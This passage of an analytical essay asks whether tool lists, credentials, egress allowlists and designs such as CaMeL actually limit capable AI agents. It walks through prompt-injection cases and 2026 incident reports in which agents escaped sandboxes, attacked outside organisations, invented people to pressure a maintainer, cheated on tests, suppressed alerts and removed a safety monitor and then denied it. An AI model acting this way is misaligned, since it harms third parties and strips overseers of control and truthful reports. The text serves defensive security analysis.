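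Without limits on length or speed, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The models were still trying to persuade, and they kept the conversations going just as long. The researchers controlled length through the models' instructions, but an interface could enforce a similar cap.

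Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of information. The cap cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

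This result only partly supports the critics' argument. Limiting how much the AI could communicate removed its entire advantage over the best people in the study, which is hard to reconcile with the view that interfaces don't matter. But the limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so the limit reduced its influence without eliminating it.

The number of readers matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that one reader in 1,000 would do some harmful thing that a system asks for, and that readers decide independently. The chance that at least one of n readers complies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% with 10 readers, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99% with 5,000. At least for effects that any one reader could cause, a weakly persuasive system can therefore come close to having a general channel if its audience is huge, but not if it reports to ten engineers. The paper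 also notes that however persuasive a system is, it may not reach the people it is trying to persuade, because messaging platforms have their own checks on who can join.

### Advice with nothing to gain from acceptance

Drexler acknowledged that advice affects the world through the people who take it, and that this can blur the line between an oracle and an agent. But he replied that an adviser need not try to get its advice accepted. Whether it does depends on how developers score it.

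Let p be the probability that the client follows the advice, and V the value of the result if they do. If the client ignores the advice, the value is zero. Developers can score the adviser in two ways.

- By results: the score is p × V.
- By results, given acceptance: the score is V.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if followed. Half of all clients follow it if the adviser describes it honestly, and 90% do if the adviser plays down the risks. If the adviser is scored on results across all clients, it averages 0.5 × 10 = 5 for honesty and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for distortion, so it has a reason to distort. If it is scored only on results when clients accept the plan, it gets 10 either way and gains nothing by misleading anyone.

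The arithmetic works only if V doesn't depend on who accepts the plan. An adviser with many clients could raise its average score by steering their choices, wording a plan so that only those with good prospects accept it. This loophole is smaller than the one Drexler closes.

Drexler didn't claim that this scoring makes the plans good. A plan with a disastrous side effect can score highly if nobody notices the side effect, so Yudkowsky's protein remains a problem. Drexler also expected competition to work against good advice. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular adviser may be the most appealing rather than the most accurate, much as false stories can win attention in the news.

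The persuasion study created the conditions Drexler advised against, because the researchers told their models to change minds. His argument does rebut the idea that a competent system with a text channel will inevitably manipulate its readers, but it doesn't show that the interface is a safeguard. His remedy changes what developers reward without restricting the text channel, and critics already accept that a system's goals help determine what it does.

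### Permission to run a script

The support desk with five tools shows how much a single general-purpose action can add. Its developer might grant a sixth tool, which runs a short script, so that the model can total the week's refunds. The developer has deliberately withheld three others.

| Withheld tool | How a script could do the same |
| --- | --- |
| Delete a customer's record | Send the database a delete command |
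| Send an e-mail | Connect to a mail server and hand over the message |
| Refund more than the fixed sum | Send a request straight to the payment service |

In the last row, the limit on refunds is a line of code inside the refund tool, so a script that contacts the payment service directly never runs it. These workarounds succeed only if the computer can reach the services and they accept its credentials. The tool list doesn't show whether either condition holds, so someone who read it would conclude that the system can't send e-mail even when it can.

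The notation that Spera used for combinations of tools makes the point exact. Let E be the set of all effects that any program could bring about on this computer, given its connections and credentials. For a fully competent system, the closure of the script tool alone is cl({script}) = E. Adding tools to a list can only enlarge its closure, and by assumption the surroundings allow nothing outside E. So if A is any list that includes the script tool and otherwise gives access only to the same surroundings,

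E = cl({script}) ⊆ cl(A) ⊆ E,

and therefore cl(A) = E. The developer can strike out every other tool without making any difference to what the system could bring about.

A real model can achieve only the part of E that its competence allows. If it can't write working programs, the script tool adds almost nothing, and the other five tools describe fairly well what the system can do. As the model gets better at programming, the same list of tools allows more effects, even though nobody has changed a permission. A developer who approved the list for last year's model has no reason to think the approval still holds.

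Developers can inspect each script before it runs, but simple inspections are easy to get around. A filter that blocks delete commands, for example, will pass a script that overwrites the same record with blanks. Better inspections help, but no checking program can be right about every script. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial behaviour. A developer can respond by making the channel less general, either by refusing every script the checker isn't sure about or by allowing only scripts in a very restricted language.

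The critics' argument applies much better to code than to text. A computer runs any valid program it receives, while a person can become suspicious of a text or ask a colleague about it. People sometimes do what a text suggests, but the capped AI in the persuasion experiment shows that even a very able writer shifts their views only part of the way.

### A superhuman system with a narrow channel

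Chess engines play far better than any person, and nobody worries about what they might do. Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, to show how little a user may understand of a program's advice. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

The example also counts against his argument. No person can check Deep Blue's reasoning, yet anyone can safely follow its advice, because the worst a legal move can do is lose a game. An unverifiable recommendation is dangerous when the options include something dangerous, and no legal chess move is. Here the allowed outputs limit the effects, however strong the engine becomes.

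But a chess engine also contains no information about anything except chess, and this may be the real reason it is harmless. A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply took that view, describing a chess program as a simple search through "a fixed narrow representation of the world". The commenter thought that a system that generates new ideas and writes programs for its own experiments would be both more effective and riskier.

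Two imaginary systems show how the explanations differ. The first is an ordinary chess engine with its output connected to a command line. It prints a move such as "Nf3", the terminal returns an unknown-command error, and nothing else happens. The engine is harmless even with a general channel because it has no skills outside chess. The second is a language model that has the skills to attack computers and deceive people, but can only output a legal chess move each turn. If it has 32 legal moves each turn, each choice carries at most 5 bits, so 40 moves carry at most 200 bits, about as much as a dozen tokens. An accomplice who knew the code could extract a short message, as with a low-bandwidth oracle that answers many questions, but an ordinary opponent would see only strange moves.

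Either limit would be enough to make a chess engine safe. Real engines have both, so we can't tell from their safety record which one is responsible. The imaginary language model is a stronger case for interfaces because it has broad competence and is still confined to the list of moves, though this also makes it useless for anything but chess.

### Where the argument stops

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that useful systems have a general channel. The conclusion about code follows almost by definition from that premise, but without it the argument doesn't apply to narrow channels such as a list of legal moves or a refund tool with a fixed limit. The premise is partly a prediction about what people will build and buy, because it assumes that developers won't settle for systems with only narrow channels.

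The word "never" is too strong because it covers every system, including chess engines, models too weak to write a working program, and a support desk system that has no tool for running scripts and whose replies go to a few trained staff. A list of allowed actions does limit what these systems can bring about. It may stop doing so when the model improves or a developer adds a tool, but it is a safeguard until then.

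The argument about general channels is also weaker than it seems, because a system can use such a channel only for effects that its surroundings allow. If engineers move the limit on refunds from the refund tool to the payment service, a script can no longer get around it, although it is the same limit on the same action. The critics can defend a narrower claim than their slogan, which is that a list of a system's tools no longer bounds what it can do once it writes programs well and has permission to run them.

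## If a system can run any program, what still limits it?

A program can compute anything its computer has the time and memory for. To do almost anything else, including the deletions, e-mails and refunds in the support desk example, it needs another system to accept a request. Whether the request succeeds depends on credentials, outbound network access, money and computing time, none of which a system gets just by writing code.

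### What code does not supply

Programming skill doesn't help much in guessing a credential. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a program that tried a billion a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the right one. A system without the key therefore has to find a copy, persuade someone to share it, or exploit a fault in the software that checks the key.

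Developers can withhold credentials by keeping them away from where the model's code runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes this design in Claude Cowork, an office assistant that works on the user's own computer. The code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, and the user's passwords stay outside it. The virtual machine gets only a token for the current session. The token has narrower rights than the user has, and someone can revoke it without disabling the user's own login. The code can still get credentials when people leave copies where it can read them, such as in a settings file or an old message. An outsider can also supply one, so a system may hold a credential that its developers never issued.

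Without outbound network access, a program that has found the password to an online service can't log in, and one that has copied a customer list can't send it anywhere. The sandbox for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, blocks the network by default. Most useful work needs some connections, so engineers usually write an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations. Data can still get out through one of those destinations, or when a person or another program moves a file out of the sandbox.

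Money buys labour, goods and most of the other resources. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, describes agents that make payments "within authorized limits". A payment service can enforce such limits by capping each payment or the daily total, or by allowing only approved payees. But a cap on one token doesn't cap the whole system's spending, because a system that holds ten tokens with a limit of £500 each can spend £5,000. A system can also spend money through permissions that may not look like spending, such as the right to start cloud computers that the company is billed for later.

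With more computing time, a system can run longer searches, try more variations and start more copies of itself. Operators limit this with quotas and time limits, or by wiping the workspace. When Claude runs code for claude.ai users, it uses an isolated workspace on Anthropic's computers, where files last only for the session. Work can still carry over if the system keeps notes elsewhere. Anthropic expects this carryover to become more of a problem as agents keep more memory between sessions, because hostile instructions that get into the memory will load again each time the agent starts. A quota on computing time also limits a system less as its competence grows, since a better program does more in an hour.

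A system can often exchange one of these resources for another. It can use a cloud account credential to get computing time, buy network connections with money, and earn money with spare computing time. A developer who grants one of these resources therefore needs to ask what the system could exchange it for, which is a question about reachable capabilities rather than contextual ones.

### Authority to make an action count

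A model that can run code is still limited by its permissions. It can write a delete command for any database, but if its account only allows reading, running the command returns an error and the record isn't deleted.

The rule of least privilege limits a program's authority. A program that compiles reports, for example, gets an account that can only read the database, whatever commands the program can write. Anthropic observes that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Cowork applies the same rule to folders on the user's computer, with separate settings for reading only, reading and writing, and reading and writing without deleting.

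Since authority is separate from availability, the number of actions a system has is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Khoo and colleagues partly recognise this when they advise organisations to list what an agent can do, such as running code or making payments, rather than assess it tool by tool. But they also describe systems with more of these abilities as inherently riskier, particularly where the abilities have a significant impact. That may be reasonable for deciding which systems to examine first, but an agent that "can make payments" might have access to only a petty-cash card or to the company's main account.

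A list of actions is even less informative for agents that operate a computer with a mouse. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on where it lands.

### An illustration: two invoice agents

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers and is considering two designs. All the figures here are invented.

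- Agent A has one tool, "pay invoice", which draws on an account with no spending cap.
- Agent B has a full command line on a computer with no network access apart from a link to the payment service. The service accepts its payment token for at most £500 a day.

Agent A has one kind of action, and Agent B has more than anyone could list. Suppose each agent starts paying fraudulent invoices and the company notices after three days. At £500 a day, Agent B has paid out at most £1,500, while Agent A may have emptied the account. Ranking the two designs by counting their actions would therefore put them in the wrong order.

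The £1,500 figure depends on how soon someone notices. With a cap of c per day and d days until discovery, the loss is at most c × d, so a year of neglect could cost 365 × £500 = £182,500. Isolation can delay discovery. Security teams that evaluated Cowork asked why their monitoring software, which checks each computer for suspicious behaviour, couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

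So far the calculation assumes that Agent B stays inside its boundary. Let p be the probability that it breaks out, and suppose that a breakout costs a further £2 million because the agent can then reach the company's other systems. Its expected loss is at most

£1,500 + p × £2,000,000.

| Probability of a breakout (p) | Addition to expected loss | Expected loss for Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | £200 | £1,700 |
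| 0.01 | £20,000 | £21,500 |

The boundary is the same in both rows, but the system's chance of getting through it differs. That chance depends largely on competence, so the protection the boundary gives does too. If Agent A's account holds £50,000, Agent B has the lower expected loss as long as p is below about 2.4%. A more competent model in the same sandbox could raise p above that, making Agent A the better choice even with both designs unchanged.

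Nobody knows precisely how likely a real system is to break out, but p isn't zero. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, so a system doesn't need a hostile aim to get out. Small probabilities also add up across many users. If 1,000 companies ran Agent B with p = 0.0001 and breakouts were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In practice, breakouts wouldn't be independent, because the companies would be using the same model and a fault it found in one sandbox would probably exist in the others.

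An average also doesn't show the worst case. Agent A can't lose more than the £50,000 in its account, while Agent B could lose over £2 million. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss might sensibly choose Agent A even when p is 0.0001.

The company could also combine the two designs by giving the single "pay invoice" tool the token with the £500 cap. That agent would lose at most £1,500 in three days and would have no command line from which to attack the boundary. If the tool has no serious faults, the narrow interface saves the company p × £2 million compared with Agent B, which is £200 at the lower value of p and £20,000 at the higher one. This supports the case for bounded interfaces, because it shows that withholding a general-purpose action becomes more valuable as a system becomes more competent, as long as the system can do its job without it.

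### A hostile request from an authorised user

Developers can also try to lower the risk by training the model to refuse. Anthropic treats such training, and filters that look for suspicious requests, as defences that affect a model's propensity but not its competence. An internal exercise in February 2026 tested this kind of defence in a difficult case.

A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the cloud credentials on the employee's computer and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt.

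Anthropic says its defences in the model rely on what the user appears to want. In this case the user had entered the instructions, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. The company adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, namely egress controls that block the transmission whatever its purpose and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

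The 25 attempts all used one prompt, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general. Claude did much better on a public benchmark of *prompt injection*, an attack that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions, often by hiding them in material it reads. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 and could adapt. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training protects a model better against suspicious text than against a plausible request from someone whose instructions it normally follows.

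A better model might have refused this particular prompt, so restricting the environment may not have been the only possible defense. But an attacker can keep rewriting a request until it looks like ordinary work, while removing the connection blocks data from being sent over it however the request is worded.

### What an allowed destination grants

An allowed connection can let through more than its owners intended. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside party reported a weakness that this created. A malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The software that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

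Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a destination allows every function a program can reach there. In this case, permission to contact Anthropic's service included permission to upload files to anyone's account. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

Some notation shows where the gap was. Let F(d, c) be the set of functions that a destination d will perform for someone who presents the credential c. If a program can reach the destinations in a set D and has the credentials in a set C, then over the network it can use

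every function in F(d, c), for any d in D and any c in C.

The allowlist limited D. Keeping the user's passwords out of the virtual machine limited C until the attacker put another credential there. Anthropic restored that limit with a checkpoint inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the current session's token and rejects any other key. The checkpoint has to be inside because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' software.

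The engineers noticed that most of the parts that failed were ones they had built themselves. The allowlist checker, which Anthropic had written for the purpose, failed, while the virtual machine and other standard components, which attackers had been testing for years, held up. In a related fault, Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust the project. So the probability p in the invoice example depends on the newest and least tested part of the boundary as well as on the model. Using a well-tested virtual machine does little to lower p if the weak point is the program that decides what may leave it.

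### Keeping untrusted text away from authority

When Anthropic staff shared the prompt from the February exercise in the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent that reads widely will eventually read something hostile, which is dangerous if the agent also has the authority to act on it.

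CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to make an agent safe without taking away its authority to act. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the paper describing it after more than two years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on his own proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads. The rough outline that follows is based on *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the design.

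1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A conventional piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, a reading model extracts it. The reading model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
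5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's policy.

The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and the capabilities in question are the tags, not the model's skills.

Suppose a user asks an invoice agent to pay the bill in the latest e-mail from a supplier. The plan has three steps: fetch the e-mail, extract the amount and account number, and pay. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the agent doesn't send it, because the planning model never receives the instruction and the plan has no such step. But the plan fixes only which tools the agent calls, not what goes into the calls, so an attacker who controls the e-mail can still change the account number. To prevent that, the developer needs a policy that refuses to pay an account number taken from an e-mail and accepts only those in the company's register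 of suppliers.

This protection makes agents less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of usefulness on 112 tasks in industrial asset management, using a coordinating agent that assigns work to four specialised agents.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | −21.4 |
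| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | −20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | −43.8 |

The models lost an average of 21.6 points, and the two strongest lost an average of 13.4. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models. The table supports this only weakly, since Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1. The trend is clearer in their second benchmark, which has 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. There, GPT-4.1 lost 40 points and GPT-5.5 lost 13.

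They also used the second benchmark to test attacks, with 949 cases for each model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, with most of the improvement coming from older models. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it less useful without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

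Other researchers have found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on a single-agent benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The comparison may not show CaMeL at its best, because the paper used an adapted version of it and proposes a competing design, which completed 59. *AgentDyn* (2026) tried 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan in response to what it finds. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of four models, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. Blocking every attack means little if the agent also completes none of its owner's tasks. However, *AgentDyn* deliberately chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so its result shows a limit of the design rather than how much usefulness it typically loses.

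Foerster and colleagues tried to move that edge by having the planning model prepare for many situations in advance. Their agents operate a computer through its screen. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in an ordinary tool-use benchmark. They report that protected agents kept up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts and 31 in one.

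Their design also let a hostile web page influence which of the prepared branches the agent took, though the page couldn't add a step to the plan. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice sent the agent to a site the attacker had chosen. Tags and policies do little to prevent this, because a policy can name actions such as "pay" or "send e-mail", but the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor.

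CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL, without any policies on the data in their tool calls. A hostile instruction in the database had no effect on the agent that read it. But the coordinator copied the text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Spera's proof allows for this kind of failure, in which parts that are safe alone become unsafe when combined. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack in their tests succeeded. The change lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average in the industrial tasks.

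The protection also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's interpreter does this. They found that CaMeL can treat a value as trusted even when untrusted data has indirectly influenced it.

### Are these limits on actions under another name?

There is a good case that designs such as CaMeL, spending caps and withheld passwords all limit a system's actions. *AgentDyn* classes CaMeL among the defences that constrain a model's action space. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers saying that similar designs "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". If paying £400 and paying £600 are different actions, a £500 spending cap allows the first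 and removes the second. Withholding a password removes every action that needs it. On this view, critics of action lists accept limits on actions but want them enforced outside the model's own software.

The other answer starts from what the system is given. With or without the cap, Agent B can write a request to pay £600 and send it to the payment service. Its outputs and operations are the same, and only the response differs. The distinction matters because the cap behaves differently from a missing tool. Like the refund limit after engineers moved it to the payment service, the cap applies to scripts as well as tools, so adding a tool later doesn't weaken it. The company can also raise, lower or cancel the cap without changing the agent.

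In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are abilities far beyond present standards, from what Bostrom called "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategic planning. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same one at the same time. Having a superpower therefore depends on other agents' abilities as well as on the technology that provides supercapabilities. A system might be far better at hacking than anyone alive today and still lack the superpower if others are using equally good systems for defence.

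Drexler was writing about the balance between rival systems rather than passwords and spending caps, so his distinction applies to Agent B only by analogy. The analogy is useful because the cap changes the situation in which the agent uses its competence, but not the competence itself. That favours the second answer.

The distinction also corrects the invoice calculation, which had p rise with the agent's competence because it assumed the boundary stayed the same while the model improved. Drexler expected defenders to use advanced AI too, testing attacks and preparing defences before a dangerous system appeared. If they find and repair faults faster than the agent can exploit them, p need not rise. He also pointed out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. But such a proof covers only the software it describes, and the failure in Cowork was in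 a separate program that checked outgoing traffic.

Both answers are defensible, because "action" can mean either what a system sends or what happens as a result. The choice matters mainly to people who check that a limit exists. An inspector who thinks of the £500 cap as a limit on Agent B's actions might look for it in the agent's list of tools and permitted commands. It wouldn't be there, because the cap is a setting in the payment service, which may belong to a different company.

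## Have outside limits held against the most capable systems?

In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted on other organisations' computers without authorisation, mostly during testing or training. These disclosures are the best evidence so far on how well a boundary like Agent B's holds against a very competent system. Cases where an agent defeated a sound limit need to be separated from cases where it used a gap someone had left, because the latter are mainly evidence about the people who set the limit rather than about the agent's competence.

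### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet, and agents with different tasks had no authorised way to communicate. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could connect to the internet to fetch them.

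The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

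Besides their programming skill, the agents had other people's security lapses to draw on. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, all with read and write access. Another found a foothold at Modal, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a customer had left open an entry point through which anyone on the internet could run code. The message board also let agents pool computing power from separate runs, so a quota on each agent would not have capped how much the group could use on one problem.

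The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

As in Cowork, an approved destination allowed far more than its owners intended. But OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents had to find new flaws to get through it, which they did twice. After their activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI's security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's timeline dates both the rebuilt service and the agents' return to the internet to 8 July. This case is the strongest evidence in the 2026 record that a competent system can overcome a limit engineers have deliberately set and repaired.

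Some other limits were missing altogether. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. In late May, an internal team had also noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

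Hugging Face's own defences worked, though late. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI also learned from that exchange that its agents were responsible.

The agents' goals mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the flag by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

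### A connection that nobody meant to leave open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

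A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the agents with a live internet connection, although they were told that they were in a simulation without one. Claude didn't have to defeat any barriers to get out, and it entered the organisations' systems with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to extend the attack. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

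Mythos 5's attempt to publish the package is a rare recorded case of an agent running into limits on several outside resources. It needed an account to publish, an e-mail address to open the account, and a phone number to get the address. It couldn't find a free phone number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It got the address anyway because it found an e-mail provider that didn't require a number. If every provider had required one, lack of money would have stopped it. Automatic checks at the public package registry removed the package after about an hour.

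Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often a sandbox fails. The count doesn't separate runs where the connection was open from those where it was properly closed, and four of the six runs used the same challenge.

Other companies' disclosures add fewer independent cases than they seem to. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a Meta model's hack of one company, disclosed in August, and a Gemini model's hacks of three companies in May. Irregular, which also ran these tests, attributed the Meta case to the environment problem Anthropic had already disclosed, so one configuration error accounts for incidents at two developers. In the Google cases, the model guessed passwords at one company and found the other two companies' credentials in a public repository.

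### A connection that evaluators left open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately let the agents go online to download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. A virtual machine separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people.

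In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being vigilant.

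Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are a weak basis for comparing the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public view.

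No agent tried to break out of the virtual machine, but this is weak evidence of the machine's strength, since agents with an open connection had less reason to attack it. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outbound data, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

AISI considers the missing instructions a contributing cause. Better instructions might have helped. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. But instructions, unlike a closed connection, depend on the model accepting them. When Anthropic later reviewed Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI runs, it found the model very hard to turn back once an attack had begun, even when told it was dealing with real developers.

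### Other cases from June to November

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the portal held only aggregate figures on spending and drug subsidies. The Associated Press doesn't say which control should have stopped the agent, so we can't tell whether a limit was missing or overcome. The case does show the value of keeping sensitive records off public systems, so that a breach of those systems can't expose them.

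On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on outgoing traffic and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and then suspended tool use for its most capable models. Less than a month earlier, the company had announced stronger controls to keep risky work off the internet. Unless this run lacked those controls, the agent got past a limit that OpenAI had recently strengthened to prevent such access.

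OpenAI's agents also used ordinary websites in ways nobody had planned. Fortune (2026) reports that they used an outside wiki as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. A public wiki accepts text from anyone, so the agents didn't need a password or a security flaw to post there. OpenAI said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack (PYMNTS, *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, 2026).

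An agent can misuse an open website without being unusually competent. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. During this work, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip went into spam and never reached the police.

Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) describes how monitoring failed in October with two agents doing coding work inside the company. One suppressed security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages applied to them. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code and later denied it. Both agents evidently had enough access to change the monitoring. A limit that an agent can change isn't really an outside limit, and the usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving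 each agent only the access its task requires.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) describes a further case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, so the case did not test any outside limit.

| Case | Intended limit | What happened to it | Outside resources | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
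| Hugging Face, July | No internet; no contact between separate agents | Agents overcame it; reasoning monitors were absent | Package service, exposed credentials, pooled computing | Intrusion into dozens of servers; some private data taken |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | No internet | Misconfigured | Open internet, weakly protected systems | Credentials and data taken; malicious package on 15 systems |
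| AISI runs, July | Sandbox, with internet open | Sandbox held; internet limit deliberately absent | Open internet, a leaked token | None found |
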